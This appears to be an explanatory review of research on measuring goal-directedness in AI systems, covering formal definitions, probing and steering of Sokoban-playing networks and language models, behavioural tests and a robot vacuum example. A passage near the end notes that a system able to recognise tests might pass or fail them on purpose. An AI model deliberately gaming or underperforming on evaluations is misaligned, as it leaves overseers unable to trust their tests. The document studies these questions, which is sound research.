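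Easy goals give lower goal-directedness scores. In one experiment, a simulated agent had to cross a grid to a goal area without falling off a cliff. When the area grew from one square to four, the score of the best policy fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies would have succeeded. When an algorithm instead searched for the goal that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked as though it was aiming only for those.

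Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose an alternative that is easier to compute. They compare two ways of generating a policy. The first is to choose a policy at random. The second is to choose rewards at random and find a policy that is nearly the best at collecting them. The more likely the second method is to produce a given policy, compared with the first, the more goal-directed that policy is. This definition doesn't require the policy to contain a signal of success either. In small simulated worlds, policies that often stayed in the same place tended to get low scores.

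### Missing cheese, a stone and a second mouse

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard use variations on the example of a mouse and its cheese to argue that no score of goal-directedness can be objective.

In the first case, there is no cheese. Every route is equally good, so a mouse looking for cheese can't be distinguished from one wandering about. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition would make any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. They note that MEG gives a score of 0 here, but that 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get. The best reply is that a score of 0 for every agent means only that the test provides no evidence. MacDermott and colleagues explicitly distinguish a lack of evidence from a lack of goal-directedness.

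The example does show a limitation, however. A mouse could search an empty maze for cheese, just as a cat can wait at an empty mousehole, and the mouse would score 0. Testers can add cheese to the maze, but they can't supply the Holy Grail for King Arthur's knights.

The second variation replaces the mouse with a stone. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this isn't a counterexample on its own, since a system can't score above 0 for an outcome it can't affect. But the analyst must still choose which options to give the stone. If its only option is to stay still, it scores 0. If the analyst lists moving left, moving right and staying still, the stone scores 0.58 bits for avoiding the cheese. Something that wanted to avoid the cheese would stay still or move away from it, so the best model gives a probability of a half to staying still, compared with a third for guessing. The reply is that analysts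 should list only actions the system can perform. This is sensible, but it requires knowing something about the system besides how it behaves.

Rajcic and Søgaard then replace the cheese with a black hole, which swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They think the result depends on what it means to affect an outcome. But the formula seems to handle this case, because if every policy leads to the same outcome, the only model left is random choice, so every mouse scores 0.

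A more serious objection is that the same goal can be described more or less finely. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if the mouse's choices affect its hunger only through whether it gets the cheese, it must score at least as highly for getting the cheese as for ending its hunger. In that case, we can't tell from the score that ending its hunger is what the mouse really wants.

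Testers could rule out some descriptions by changing the conditions, such as by offering cheese that isn't filling or another food, much as devaluation experiments do with rats. Some descriptions will still fit every test tried so far. That may not bother a follower of Dennett, because those descriptions all make the same predictions about the tests. It should matter more to someone deciding whether to trust an AI system, because the descriptions may make different predictions about a situation that nobody has tested.

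In the last variation, two mice respond to each other. The standard calculation doesn't allow such loops, and the game theory methods that do can take exponentially longer as the number of possible decisions grows. Analysts can avoid the loop by letting each mouse respond only to the other's previous move. They can then keep one mouse's policy fixed and treat it as part of the other's surroundings. This gives a usable score, but only against that opponent. The score may also be misleading if the test is too short, because a mouse that moves away from the cheese to bluff its rival would look like one with a poor sense of smell.

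Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that these scores measure how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They think researchers can keep using the scores but should state the assumptions behind them. This seems right, but a score can depend on assumptions without being subjective. Anyone who uses the same options, observations and tests will get 0.53 bits for the mouse that finds the cheese 90 per cent of the time.

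### Adapting to a different world

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. For example, a company would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock blocking a pipe wouldn't change if the pipe became wider, so it isn't an agent, however well it blocks the water.

The main example is a mouse on ice. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time, and the mouse goes the way it chooses 75 per cent of the time but otherwise slips the opposite way. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70 per cent. If it chooses left, the chance is 30 per cent. If the ice became so slippery that the mouse went the way it chose only 25 per cent of the time, these two chances would swap, and a mouse that knew this would choose left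 in order to slide right.

The formal method separates ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position, from mechanisms, such as how slippery the ice is. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, lets the mouse learn about the change and checks whether its policy changes. These tests can also show what the mouse wants. If its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice but would still adapt to changes in what gets it the cheese, so position matters to it only as a means.

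A thermostat fails this test. Levine points out that if somebody connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will call for more cooling as the room gets colder. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the air conditioner, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat a policy trained by trial and error the same way. Once training stops, the policy can't adapt to a change in the effects of its actions, but training could have produced a different policy. In their view, simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

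It is less clear which signals this definition requires. A system could adapt by learning from rewards, which are training signals, or by scoring its options and planning again. But it could also use a lookup table. For example, a machine could detect which of two levers is fitted and run the sequence stored for that lever, adapting correctly to a change of lever without rating anything. However, its designer would have to prepare a sequence for every possible change, and the formal version of the definition allows a very wide range of changes. So in practice, either the system or the process that made it has to work out new policies.

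Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt which shows that an observer can recover an approximate causal model of the surroundings from the choices of any agent that adapts well enough. Suppose one treatment cures 80 per cent of patients with a hidden condition and 20 per cent of those without it, while another cures 50 per cent of both groups. The first is better if more than half of the patients have the condition. An observer who varies this proportion and notes when a doctor switches treatments learns something about how effective the doctor thinks they are. The observer can build up the causal model by combining many tests like this.

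The theorem doesn't show how the agent stores this model, or even that the stored form is recognisable. The model also covers only what actions lead to, which is different from a signal of how well the present attempt is going. The doctor could choose the right treatment every time without ever learning whether a patient recovered.

Other researchers have adopted the definition by Kenton and colleagues. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), for example, bases its account of "functional agency" on it. MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom worked on the original, criticise the definition because an analyst must decide which variables are mechanisms. They show that the same mouse is an agent in one diagram and not in another, depending only on how the analyst labels the variables. The definition's main advantage over MEG is that it tests how a system would respond to changes, and they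 suggest that calculating MEG under such changes might combine the strengths of both.

### Learning from consequences

In Kenton and colleagues' definition, how a system was made matters because the process could have turned out differently. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that having a goal requires a particular kind of history. Butlin starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's account of action as behaviour that a system has learned to produce in response to an internal state, partly because that state indicates something about the surroundings. For example, a bird learns to peck when it sees red pellets because they taste good.

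Butlin objects that this would count some systems as agents even though they don't seem to have goals. AlexNet, a program from 2012, learned to sort images into 1,000 categories. It learned to respond to an internal pattern for pandas because the pattern indicates pandas, so it meets Dretske's conditions. But it only labels pictures, and Butlin doesn't think it pursues anything.

AlexNet's training differed in two ways from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. After each image, AlexNet received the correct answer, while a reward doesn't specify what the right action would have been. AlexNet's answers also had no effect on which image came next, while an action in a game affects the situations that follow. A program that learns from rewards can therefore learn to take an action because of what it leads to.

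The rule for stored values described earlier can be extended to do this. It then adjusts the latest action's value, Q, in proportion to:

R + γ × Q(best next action) − Q(latest action)

R is the immediate reward, and γ determines how much later rewards count. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an action with a value of 0 earns no reward but leads to a situation where the best action has a value of 10. The result is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the program raises the first action's value. Over many attempts, credit for a reward passes back to the earlier actions that made it possible. Researchers call the result of this calculation an error, but it measures how far off a prediction was, not the difference between the present state and a target.

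Butlin's account requires a training signal that reflects the consequences of actions over time. It doesn't seem to require any signal when the system acts. If so, a policy that is no longer being trained can still have a goal because of how it learned, although Kenton and colleagues wouldn't call the policy alone an agent.

This gives an odd result for chess. A program that learned from wins and losses would have the goal of winning, but a program with hand-written rules apparently wouldn't, even if it searched millions of positions for a route to checkmate. Dennett raised a similar difficulty for Dretske, asking why learning should matter more than evolution or design. Butlin replies that without a requirement of this kind, thermostats and certain plants would be agents, but he grants that the requirement needs a fuller defence.

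The difference between the two kinds of training may also matter less than it seems. The essay *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* considers several reasons to expect reinforcement learning to produce agents and repeatedly calls them "not strong evidence". For example, rewards can teach a simulated robot to do a backflip that nobody could have demonstrated, but this may only mean that rewards provide a training signal in more situations.

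Goal-conditioned policies trained by imitation are hard to classify under Butlin's account. Like AlexNet, they receive a correct answer for each example. But an action counts as correct because of the state that followed it, so the examples contain information about consequences even without a reward.

### Eight definitions and five cases

The table also includes the definition of an optimiser as a system that searches for high-scoring options, and the cybernetic definition based on feedback. In the table, "chess program" means one that uses hand-written rules, and "goal-conditioned policy" means one that is no longer being trained.

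| Definition | Signal required | Thermostat | Chess program | Looping blind sequence | Goal-conditioned policy | Bottle cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-based | Option scores | No | Yes | No | Only if it searches internally | No |
| Feedback-based | Error signal | Yes | Doubtful | No | Perhaps | No |
| Intentional stance | None | Barely | Yes | Probably not | Yes | No |
| Optimising system | None | Yes | Yes, if it usually wins | Yes | Yes | No |
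| Agent or device | None | Borderline | Yes | Probably not | Usually | No |
| Maximum entropy goal-directedness | None | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adapting to changed effects | None strictly, but usually one in whatever adapts | With its designer | If it gets the new rules | With its planner | With its training process | With its designer |
| Learning from consequences | Training signal | No | No | No | Doubtful | No |

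Each verdict on the optimising system applies to the device together with its surroundings. The goal-conditioned policy does well on the behavioural definitions only in situations similar to its training. Its MEG score also depends on including its instructions among the variables, because a policy that goes to a different place each time might otherwise look aimless.

The four definitions that require no signal are all behavioural. Any scores or desires in them are part of the observer's description and need not correspond to anything inside the system. The search-based and feedback-based definitions are structural, but each requires something different inside the system, so they give nearly opposite results for the thermostat and the chess program.

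Some animals may have a signal that fits neither structural definition. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a study by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues that found brain activity in mice that tracks how far the animal has progressed through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard interpret this to mean that the mice can follow their progress without representing the goal itself. Such a signal neither rates possible actions nor measures the distance from a target.

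Under the last two definitions, the signal can be in whatever made the system. Butlin's definition treats the system's history as giving it a goal of its own, while Kenton and colleagues include the maker in the agent. Even a bottle cap gets a qualified yes in their row because its designers would have made a different cap for a different bottle, but this doesn't make the cap alone an agent.

The behavioural definitions become harder to satisfy as the tests become more varied. A blind mouse can score 1 bit while the cheese stays on the left, but not once the cheese moves around. A mouse then has to respond to where the cheese is to do well, which is close to what premise 2 of the argument for signals requires. But it doesn't need to find out whether it succeeded. A mouse that smells the cheese, turns towards it and never notices whether it has arrived would still score the full 1 bit.

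## How to tell whether a system has goals

Someone who looked inside that mouse for a check on whether it had reached the cheese would find none, and might wrongly conclude that it had no goal. They could make the same mistake about a robot that plans its route and then follows it without sensor feedback, because the robot no longer uses the scores it gave its options once it starts moving. In a neural network, an evaluation may be spread over many numbers, none of which looks like a score.

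An observer can easily find a signal of success and wrongly assume that the system uses it. For example, an engineer who finds an accurate charge forecast in an electric car's memory might conclude that the motor uses it to save charge, when the car only shows it on the display.

### From reading a signal to changing it

Researchers usually look for signals in a neural network by using a probe, a small program that learns to predict some fact from the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing an input. For example, they might record a network's activations during 1,000 attempts at a task, train a probe on 800 of them to predict which attempts succeed, and test it on the other 200. A common measure of accuracy, AUROC, is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect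 prediction.

A probe trained on a network's activations may accurately distinguish the network's successes from its failures even if the network doesn't evaluate itself. The probe may infer the result from a description of the problem, which is also in the activations, or it may have learned to recognise hard problems. Researchers can test the first explanation by training the same kind of probe on the raw input, and the second by comparing a success and a failure on the same problem.

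Even if the probe passes both checks, the network may not use the information. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see what the network does. They can set some activations to zero, add numbers that push them in a chosen direction (steering), or copy in activations from a different run (patching). They also need to make comparable random changes, since damaging a network almost anywhere can alter its behaviour.

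If we raise a system's signal of success, we should expect the system to behave as if it were succeeding, which may well make it less successful, as with the candle under the feedback heater's thermometer.

### Plans in a puzzle game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a network that learned to play from rewards alone. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries numbers forward from one moment to the next. The researchers gave it no model of the game and no search procedure, but it solves more levels if it has extra time before its first move.

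*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether a network of this kind was planning. The researchers trained probes to predict, for every square of the board, whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction. They trained similar probes for the squares the player would step onto. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network stored for that square, but predicted much better than probes given the board itself. The predicted moves usually formed routes from boxes to targets, and became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait.

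They then tried to change the plan. They built 400 levels, each with a short route that the network normally took and a longer one. In half of the levels the routes were for the player, and in the other half for a box. The researchers added the activations that their probes associated with "never" to squares on the short route, and those for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An attempt counted only if the network went on to solve the level by the long route. These are the success rates, compared with random changes of a similar size:

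| Layer changed | Player's route, probe | Player's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random changes worked surprisingly often, presumably because almost any disruption of the short route can make the long one more attractive. Their results also varied a lot between sets of random numbers. The comparison is clearest for boxes in the third layer, where the probe's changes worked about 20 times as often as the random ones.

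This went well beyond earlier research. In 2023 Ulisse Mini and colleagues studied a network that solves mazes, and in 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues found signs that a chess network looks ahead. Bush and colleagues point out that the chess study didn't investigate whether the network could plan more generally.

However, representing future moves is not the same as evaluating them. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) looked for an evaluation by working out how a similar network builds its plans. The network stores 96 grids of numbers, called channels, and the paper found that 59 of them hold the plan. Erasing what those 59 channels carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 per cent, while erasing only 37 of the plan channels, chosen at random, still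 reduced it by 41.3 per cent.

Changing these channels directly also controlled the network better than using probes did. For the player's movements, it produced the intended action 53.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20.7 per cent with a probe. The probes had given some weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan.

The network builds routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative activations that spread back along a route and erase it. If two directions are active for the same box, each weakens the other until only the stronger remains. Taufeeque and colleagues compare these activations to a value function, which rates actions by the reward they will lead to.

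The comparison is only partly right. The network loses 0.1 points per step, so a 6-step route should be worth 0.4 points more than a 10-step route, but the activations don't reflect this difference. The network usually chooses short routes because they join up sooner, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it choose a longer one. The activations are therefore crude option scores. They determine which of several competing pushes the network will make before it moves, but they depend on whether a push belongs to a connected route, not on how much reward it will bring.

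The network also has an output trained to predict future reward, which it probably calculates by counting the squares in its plan. But it produces this prediction alongside its choice of move and doesn't use it to make the choice. Anyone who looked only for a good prediction of reward would find this output and miss the evaluation the network uses to choose its moves, which is spread over dozens of channels.

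Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that runs a search of its own. That seems fair if growing and pruning routes counts as searching.

### A language model in a grid world

The internal workings of large language models are much harder to examine. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* studied GPT-OSS-20B, which received a text map and had to move to a goal square one step at a time. The model did worse on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting the map, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just repeating a fixed route.

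A useless key did affect the model's behaviour. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that it had learned during training to associate keys with progress in games.

Probes could recover a rough map from the model's activations, with about 70 to 75 per cent of squares correct. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the recovered one. The researchers take this to mean that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate internal map, not from a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal in an open grid, so some of these moves would be right on the recovered map by chance. Overall,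 about 87 per cent of the model's moves were right on the real map, compared with 82.5 per cent on the recovered one.

Probes could also estimate the distance to the goal, and were off by about three steps on average. This distance looks like an error signal, but nobody has shown that the model uses it. The researchers patched in activations from runs in which the goal or the player was somewhere else, so that a different move was correct. Patching one layer at a time didn't change the model's move in any of 456 runs.

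Patching every layer at once did change it, but this is weak evidence. Replacing every layer's activations for the map is close to showing the model a different map, and replacing them just before the model answers is close to copying in a different answer. The failures with single layers are weak evidence too, because the model may use its estimate of distance in a way that a change to one layer can't disrupt. *Stories in Space* (2026) found that the effect of steering a language model at one layer faded after a few more layers, but lasted to the output when the researchers steered a range of layers.

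Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to recognise goal-directed systems from their activations, rather than searching for particular signals. They reasoned that a policy has to look further ahead when rewards are rare. To test this, they further trained copies of the language model Llama-2-7B on maths problems. Some copies received a training signal for every token (a word or part of a word), and others for only one random token in each solution. The classifier learned to tell the two groups apart. It also worked on models trained on a different set of maths problems, where it correctly placed models that had learned from ten tokens between the two extremes.

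The classifier detects something about how the models learned, but probably not goal-directedness. A random token in the middle of a solution isn't a distant outcome, so training a model on it doesn't particularly encourage planning ahead. The classifier might instead be detecting how much the training changed each model. Xu and Rivera describe their results as preliminary.

### Whether language models use estimates of their own success

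Several studies from 2026 found that a language model's activations predict whether it will succeed. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations recorded before a model wrote anything. For GPT-OSS-20B on maths problems, the AUROC was 0.78 when the model reasoned briefly and 0.64 when it reasoned at length, even though it solved more problems with longer reasoning. They also used such probes to send each question to a suitable model, which cut costs by up to 70 per cent on one set of problems. This shows only that an outside program can use the signal.

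In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) tested whether such probes only recognise hard questions. A probe used the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning on logic puzzles to predict whether the model would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.758. On a second set of questions, simple measures of difficulty and the model's confidence in its words did about as well. But given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74 per cent of the time, which difficulty can't explain. A second language model that read only the text did about as well as the probe, so the text contained much of the same information.

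Kirin then tried to use the signal to improve the model's reasoning. The methods included steering the model and giving it more computation on questions it seemed likely to get wrong, but none worked. Kirin compares the signal to a fuel gauge, since moving the needle doesn't put fuel in the tank.

*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with a tiny model that combines six numbers to reach a target and can backtrack from dead ends. By the end of an attempt, probes could predict whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of about 0.94. But steering towards correctness didn't reliably help. In two of the better trials, out of 256 problems, it corrected 5 answers each time but spoiled 4 in one trial and 3 in the other.

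The models may still use the signal despite these failures. Convincing someone they are on the right track doesn't improve their arithmetic, and may stop them from checking it. A better test would be whether the model backtracks less when researchers raise the signal and more when they lower it. Nwadike and colleagues found that steering changed how often the model backtracked, but they were looking for better reasoning.

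Some models also appear not to act on information they have. *From Actions to Understanding* (Kaur, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) studied Llama-2-7B on simulated household tasks. Probes could detect at each step whether the model was on course to succeed. Yet once it had gone wrong, it often kept going, in one case by searching for a roll of paper in a drawer that didn't exist. In preliminary tests, steering the model towards success improved its results.

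Removing the signal can greatly impair a system, but the result is hard to interpret. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, identified the 1 per cent of neurons in a layer that best predicted success, and set them to zero. The model's score on a maths test fell from 75.2 per cent to between 1.2 and 37 per cent, depending on the layer, though it could still recall facts about as well as before. Removing random neurons made almost no difference. However, the neurons that predicted success may have other functions that reasoning depends on, so the loss of the signal may not be what lowered the score. The researchers call their evidence preliminary, and note that these neurons may overlap with ones that have unusually large activations.

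The best evidence that a language model uses an estimate of success comes from Kumaran, Daw and colleagues' *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). They gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an option to decline. They compared its activations on 50 correctly answered questions, 25 where it was confident and 25 where it wasn't, and used the difference to steer it towards lower or higher confidence on 500 other questions. It declined 66.5 per cent of the questions at the lowest confidence setting and only 7 per cent at the highest. Its accuracy on the questions it answered also fell, from 59.2 to 53.7 per cent, as one would expect if it had become overconfident.

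One weakness is that the researchers measured confidence partly by how unlikely the model was to decline, so their steering may have directly made declining less likely without changing any estimate of success. But they also measured the confidence of another model, GPT-4o, before it had the option to decline, and this predicted which questions it later declined. Together, these results make it likely that some models use an estimate of success to decide whether to answer. They don't show that a model uses one to guide itself through a long task.

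### Six tests from the outside

Often nobody can look inside a system, or nobody understands what is there. The following tests need only its behaviour:

| Test | Signal that "yes" suggests | Feedback controller | Blind sequence | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disturb it midway. Does it still succeed? | Error signal | Yes, within limits | Usually not | Only in familiar situations |
| Move the target. Does it follow? | Error signal, or new option scores | Yes, if it senses the target | No | No, unless a familiar cue moves too |
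| Reverse what its actions do. Does it adapt? | Option scores from an updated model, or a training signal | No | No | Not without more training |
| Make the outcome worthless. Does it stop trying? | Up-to-date option scores | No | No | No |
| Cut off feedback. Does it falter? | Error signal or completion test | Yes | No | Yes, if it needs a cue at each step |
| Finish the job for it. Does it stop? | Completion test | It pauses while the error is zero | No | Only if its cue disappears |

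The disturbance should be one the system couldn't have detected in advance. Otherwise, a feedforward system can cancel it without measuring the result. Even then, recovery isn't conclusive, because the blind machine that turns parts in an endless loop recovers from a knock without any signal.

Testers should move the target both before the system starts and while it is acting. A robot that looks once, plans and then drives without looking again will follow the target only if it was moved before the start. Moving the target separately from whatever usually accompanies it, as with the useless key, also helps show what the system is following.

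Weakening the effects of a system's actions is a much easier test than reversing them. A controller that normally halves its error at every step will still reach its target if its motor loses half its power, but more slowly. If the motor runs backwards, each correction adds half of the error, so an error of 10 grows to 15, 22.5 and then 33.75. To recover, the system has to detect that its actions now have the opposite effect.

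In the devaluation test, which psychologists use on rats, the experimenter makes the outcome worthless. Of the six tests, it is the only one that a feedback controller, a blind sequence and a habit all fail. It is also the hardest to apply to a machine, because an outcome that is worthless to the machine's owner may still be what the machine is directed at.

Cutting off feedback is a rough version of setting activations to zero. If the feedback heater's thermometer sticks at 18 degrees, the heater gives 18 units of heat whatever happens, like the open-loop heater, so the room falls to 8 degrees when it is 10 degrees below zero outside. But a system may need its senses for reasons other than measuring success, as a snake needs to see the frog before it strikes. Supplying false feedback is more informative, because testers can predict what the system should do if it treats the feedback as a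 sign of success.

The last test also works in reverse, by undoing the result just before the system finishes. The greylag goose that kept pulling after the egg had gone failed this version.

None of these tests shows whether a system estimates its chances of success. The best way to check is to give the system the option to quit, as Kumaran and colleagues did, and see whether it quits when its chances are poor but before it has failed.

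### A robot vacuum cleaner

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charging dock whenever its battery runs low, and its owner wants to know whether it has the goal of charging itself.

An observer picks up the robot on its way back to its dock and puts it down across the room. The robot turns and heads for the dock. Then she moves the dock to another wall. The robot drives to where the dock used to be, turns on the spot until it detects the dock's infrared beacon, and goes to the new position. So it isn't following a fixed list of movements. It seems to store a location and to use the direction of the beacon as an error signal.

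Next she swaps the wires to the machine's two motors, so that steering left turns it right. It turns away from the beacon, corrects in the wrong direction and keeps going in circles for the rest of the evening. It has no way to learn that the effect of its steering has been reversed.

After repairing the wires, she unplugs the dock and puts a working one in the next room, which the robot has already mapped. The robot returns to the dead dock and sits there until its battery is flat. She charges it by hand, and the next day it does the same. Either the robot doesn't rate docks by whether they charge it, or it hasn't learned that the dead dock doesn't charge it.

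When she covers the robot's infrared sensor a metre from the dock, it stops and searches, so it relies on the beacon. When she lifts it onto the dock with its wheels still turning, they stop. She suspects the dock stops them by pressing a small switch on the robot. When she presses the switch herself in the middle of the floor, the robot stops there and stays until its battery runs out.

The robot has an error signal and a completion test, and nothing suggests that it compares options. Its behaviour is directed at an outcome, which seems to be getting its switch pressed rather than charging. It normally achieves this by following a beacon. In an ordinary home this always leads to charging, so the owner would never have noticed the difference without the tests.

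She still can't be sure, because a robot that wanted to charge itself but couldn't learn that a dock was broken or a switch was faulty would have behaved the same way. She could look for evidence that her robot learns other things about docks, such as to avoid one where it once got stuck. That would make it harder to blame its visits to the dead dock on an inability to learn.

### What testing leaves open

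No finite set of tests can rule out every other explanation. Suppose a system observes 20 yes-or-no facts and has four possible actions. It can face 1,048,576 different situations. If testers check 1,000 of them, more than a million remain, and the results are consistent with any of the four actions in each. The number of policies that would pass every test therefore has about 630,000 digits.

Most of those policies are absurd, and testers can reasonably ignore them. But their conclusion then depends on assuming that the system is fairly simple, as well as on the tests. Some of the policies are also simple, such as looking for red things instead of doors, and testers may not think to rule this out by trying a door of another colour.

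*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* points out that more tests don't help much if the system can recognise them, because it might pass or fail on purpose. The paper also cites a proof by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal from its behaviour. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent always pursues its goal optimally and adapts perfectly to new surroundings, which language models are unlikely to do.

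Failing the tests doesn't prove that a system has no goal either. A robot that carries out its own plan without feedback would fail most of them if testing began after it had finished planning. The man who wrote a will to provide for his children can't respond to anything that happens to them after his death.

Looking inside a network can reduce this uncertainty, because the same fixed numbers, called weights, determine how it behaves in both tested and untested situations. Taufeeque and colleagues studied a network that had trained only on 10 by 10 boards. Once they understood how it extended its routes, they multiplied the weights responsible by 1.4, and it solved a 40 by 40 level. But even in this small network, they could not work out what 21 of the 96 channels do.
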